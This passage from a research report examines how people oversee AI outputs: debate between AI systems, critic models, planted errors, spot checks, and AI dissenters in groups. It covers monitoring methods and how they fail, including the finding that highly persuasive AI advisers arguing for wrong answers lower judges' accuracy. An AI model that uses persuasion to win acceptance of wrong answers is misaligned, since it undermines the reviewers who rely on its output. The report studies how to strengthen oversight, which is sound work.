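| Discrimination, d′ | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Response bias, c | 0.00 | −0.38 |

The questions made people more willing to accept any response and hardly changed their ability to tell good ones from bad. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the responses suited people's stated preferences better. But a response can satisfy a preference and still fail a separate requirement. If someone said they wanted to install a lock themselves, the AI might recommend one they could install but that would arrive too late. When a response contained an error, people accepted it 60% of the time if the error was in a part of the decision they had answered a question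 about, and 43% of the time if it was elsewhere.

Participants who answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, though their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. A company could easily introduce this feature to improve its answers without noticing that it also weakens review. As a precaution, the company could list the user's firm requirements beside the finished answer, so that the reader can check each one separately from the preferences.

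### An opposing AI

Forcing people to think helps less when they don't know enough to find the flaw. Debate helps them by having one AI argue for an answer and another against it. The hope is that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories that the AI systems could read and the human judges could not.

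Judges chose the correct answer from two options 60% of the time without help, 78% after hearing from a single AI adviser, and 88% after a debate. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Each format had a total limit of 900 words, so extra text does not explain why judges did better in debates. Such a limit also reduces overload. The systems could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the original text.

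More persuasive advisers made judges less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. Khan and colleagues found this with AI judges, not human ones, but the arithmetic shows why it could happen. With a single adviser who is equally likely to defend either answer,

accuracy = ½ × [P(believed when right) + P(disbelieved when wrong)].

If an adviser is so persuasive that the judge always believes it, accuracy falls to 50%. In a debate, what matters is how much more persuasive the side with the right answer is. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players, which gives

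P(right side wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)),

where the gap is the rating of the side defending the right answer minus that of the other side. A gap of 100 points gives 64% accuracy, and a gap of 200 gives 76%. Making both debaters equally more persuasive changes nothing. Accuracy rises only if the extra skill helps the truthful side more, as it did in these experiments. It would fall if the extra skill helped the side defending the wrong answer more.

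Verified quotations probably contributed to that advantage. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to tell. When human judges chose wrongly after a debate, the most common reason was that the truthful debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

Debate has also helped people judge questions about the real world. In Rahman and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate, but went from 61% to 60% after a discussion with a single adviser. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after a debate, but did not improve significantly with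 a single adviser. However, the debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was only eight points above the 50% expected from guessing.

These comparisons exaggerate how much debate would help with an ordinary AI system, because few companies would use an adviser that is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues ran a more realistic test, in which 192 people knew that the model was usually right. It answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Everyone could question the model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

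People who read both arguments moved less towards the model's preferred answer. The average shift would take an undecided person to about 74% confidence in that answer, compared with 83% without the arguments. In an unplanned analysis, people who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, and their stated probabilities matched the outcomes less well. The two-sided explanations described earlier had a similar advantage on wrong answers, which made up half of the answers in that study.

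Debate can also fail for other reasons. In the research that Carro and colleagues review, short debates did not help human judges answer hard reading questions when the judges lacked full access to the information, and debate helped only when the debaters knew the answers better than the judge. Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI is risky too. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of several oversight methods in which debate did best, but every method worked less well as the system under review became stronger.

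Debate can reduce an AI system's unearned authority, but it can also worsen the reviewer's overload. Each judgement in Rahman's study took about 11 minutes, which is too long to spend on every paragraph of a report. An alternative that takes less of the reviewer's time is a critic, an AI system that looks only for faults in another system's output. For the report on nurse shortages, a critic could list the references it couldn't find, so that the official would only have to search for those few. But a critic that must always find something will raise false alarms, and one based on the same model as the system it checks may share that system's mistakes.

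### Planted errors, spot checks and accuracy records

Overseers can learn how far to trust an AI by finding out which of its answers were right, as participants in the chatbot experiment described earlier did. At work, someone usually has to pay for this feedback. People buy less feedback about confident human advisers, so an organisation shouldn't leave reviewers to decide which answers to check.

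Random spot checks avoid that problem because confident answers are as likely to come up as hesitant ones. If a share *e* of the answers is wrong, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e).

This gives 19 checks if 15% of the answers are wrong, but 149 if only 2% are. A single reviewer may never do 149 checks, but a department can pool its results. The record is most useful if it separates confident answers from hedged ones and separates types of task. A doctor who can see that 12 of the last 100 confident answers about drug interactions were wrong has a better guide to their reliability than the system's tone. The record would have to start again when the developer changes the model.

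An organisation can test the reviewer, as well as spot-checking the AI, by planting known errors in outputs and counting how many the reviewer approves. The share approved is a direct estimate of the false acceptance rate. Small tests are imprecise. If a reviewer misses 8 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 40%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. An organisation would need about 170 planted errors in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the short version's 40% rate and the long version's 55% rate in the invented example at the start.

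The planted errors also have to resemble the ones the AI makes. In Zheng's pilot, people were much better at finding broken requirements than factual errors, so a test using only broken requirements would have overstated how well they catch factual errors. The test should include correct outputs as well, or it will reward people for rejecting everything. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss before the document goes out.

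Planting errors may improve review as well as measure it, because reviewers who know there are mistakes have more reason to look for them. This should help most when reviewers defer to the system's apparent authority or stop paying attention after hundreds of correct outputs. It won't help someone who has five minutes to read a ten-minute report, though if they miss many of the errors in the second half, that would be a good argument for giving them more time.

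### Limits and dissent in groups

When a group reviews an AI's work, or has an AI as a member, the organisers can limit how often the AI speaks. This would help most if the AI gains influence by filling the chat or by proposing the first solution. The limit should be built into the software, since the AI in Choi's teams wrote long messages despite instructions to be brief. Making the AI wait until everyone has written down an opinion would counter the advantage of going first, but the group may miss a useful idea or hear it too late. Several of the studies described earlier limited an AI's turns but did not compare different limits, so they can't show how much a limit reduces deference.

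A group can also use an AI to support people who disagree. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into groups of three senior members and one junior member. The senior and junior members had reasons to prefer different options. About every eight messages, an AI questioned the view that most of the group seemed to hold. Satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 out of 7, and rose most among junior members. Members did not feel significantly safer expressing disagreement.

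*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* extended this research to 24 groups and added a version meant to protect junior members. They could send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. But junior members' average sense of safety fell from 4.25 without the AI to 3.17 with it. Some senior members dismissed the messages because they came from a machine. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." A junior member whose objection is dismissed this way can't openly defend it.

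The larger study probably includes the same groups as the earlier paper, so it isn't independent support for the AI that only questioned the majority. In that condition, the average and spread of junior members' safety scores are identical in both papers. The tasks also had no right answers, and about 80% of the time the groups chose the option that senior members preferred. The results therefore show that an AI that questions the majority can make people more satisfied with a group's decision, but not that it leads to better decisions.

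For a group reviewing AI output, a human dissenter may be more useful than an AI one, since people can ignore a machine's objections. A single dissenting AI reduced conformity in most of Tsuchiya and Baba's comparisons, but those participants were working alone. A committee could assign one member to find the strongest objection to the AI's proposal, and rotate the role each time so that no one gets a reputation for being difficult.

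### When people reject correct answers

Any remedy that makes people more suspicious may lead them to reject good work. Whether it is worth using depends on how often the AI is wrong:

net benefit per output = q × a × L − (1 − q) × b × R − t.

Here q is the share of outputs that are wrong, a is the fall in the false acceptance rate, and b is the rise in the share of correct outputs that people reject. L is the harm from approving a wrong output, R is the harm from rejecting a correct one, and t is the cost of the extra time.

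Suppose a remedy lowers the false acceptance rate by 16 points and makes people reject an additional 5% of the correct outputs, roughly the changes in the experiment with meals. If a quarter of 1,000 outputs are wrong, reviewers approve 40 fewer wrong outputs and reject about 38 more correct ones. If only 5% are wrong, they approve 8 fewer wrong outputs and reject about 48 more correct ones. In the second case, leaving aside the extra time, the remedy is worth using only if a wrong approval does about six times as much harm as a wrong rejection. Most of these experiments used AI systems that were wrong between a quarter and half of the time, so suspicion looks more useful in them than it would be with a more accurate system.

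The same calculation applies to what an interface should show. In Kim's experiment, people rejected the most wrong answers when they saw sources without an explanation, but accepted the most right ones when they saw both. If approving a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally harmful, showing sources with an explanation is better once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. If approving a wrong answer is ten times as harmful, sources alone are better until the AI is right about 93% of the time.

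Review can even make an accurate system's answers worse. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants were right 71% of the time after questioning the model, while the model was right 75% of the time. They would have done better by always accepting its answer. But then they would have caught none of its errors, which would be dangerous wherever a single error could do serious harm.

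One way to reduce errors from deference is to let reviewers decline to decide when they are unsure. Khan and colleagues found that when they kept only judgements made with at least 75% confidence after a debate, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy on those was 94%. An organisation could send the rest to someone with more time, more knowledge or access to the original documents.
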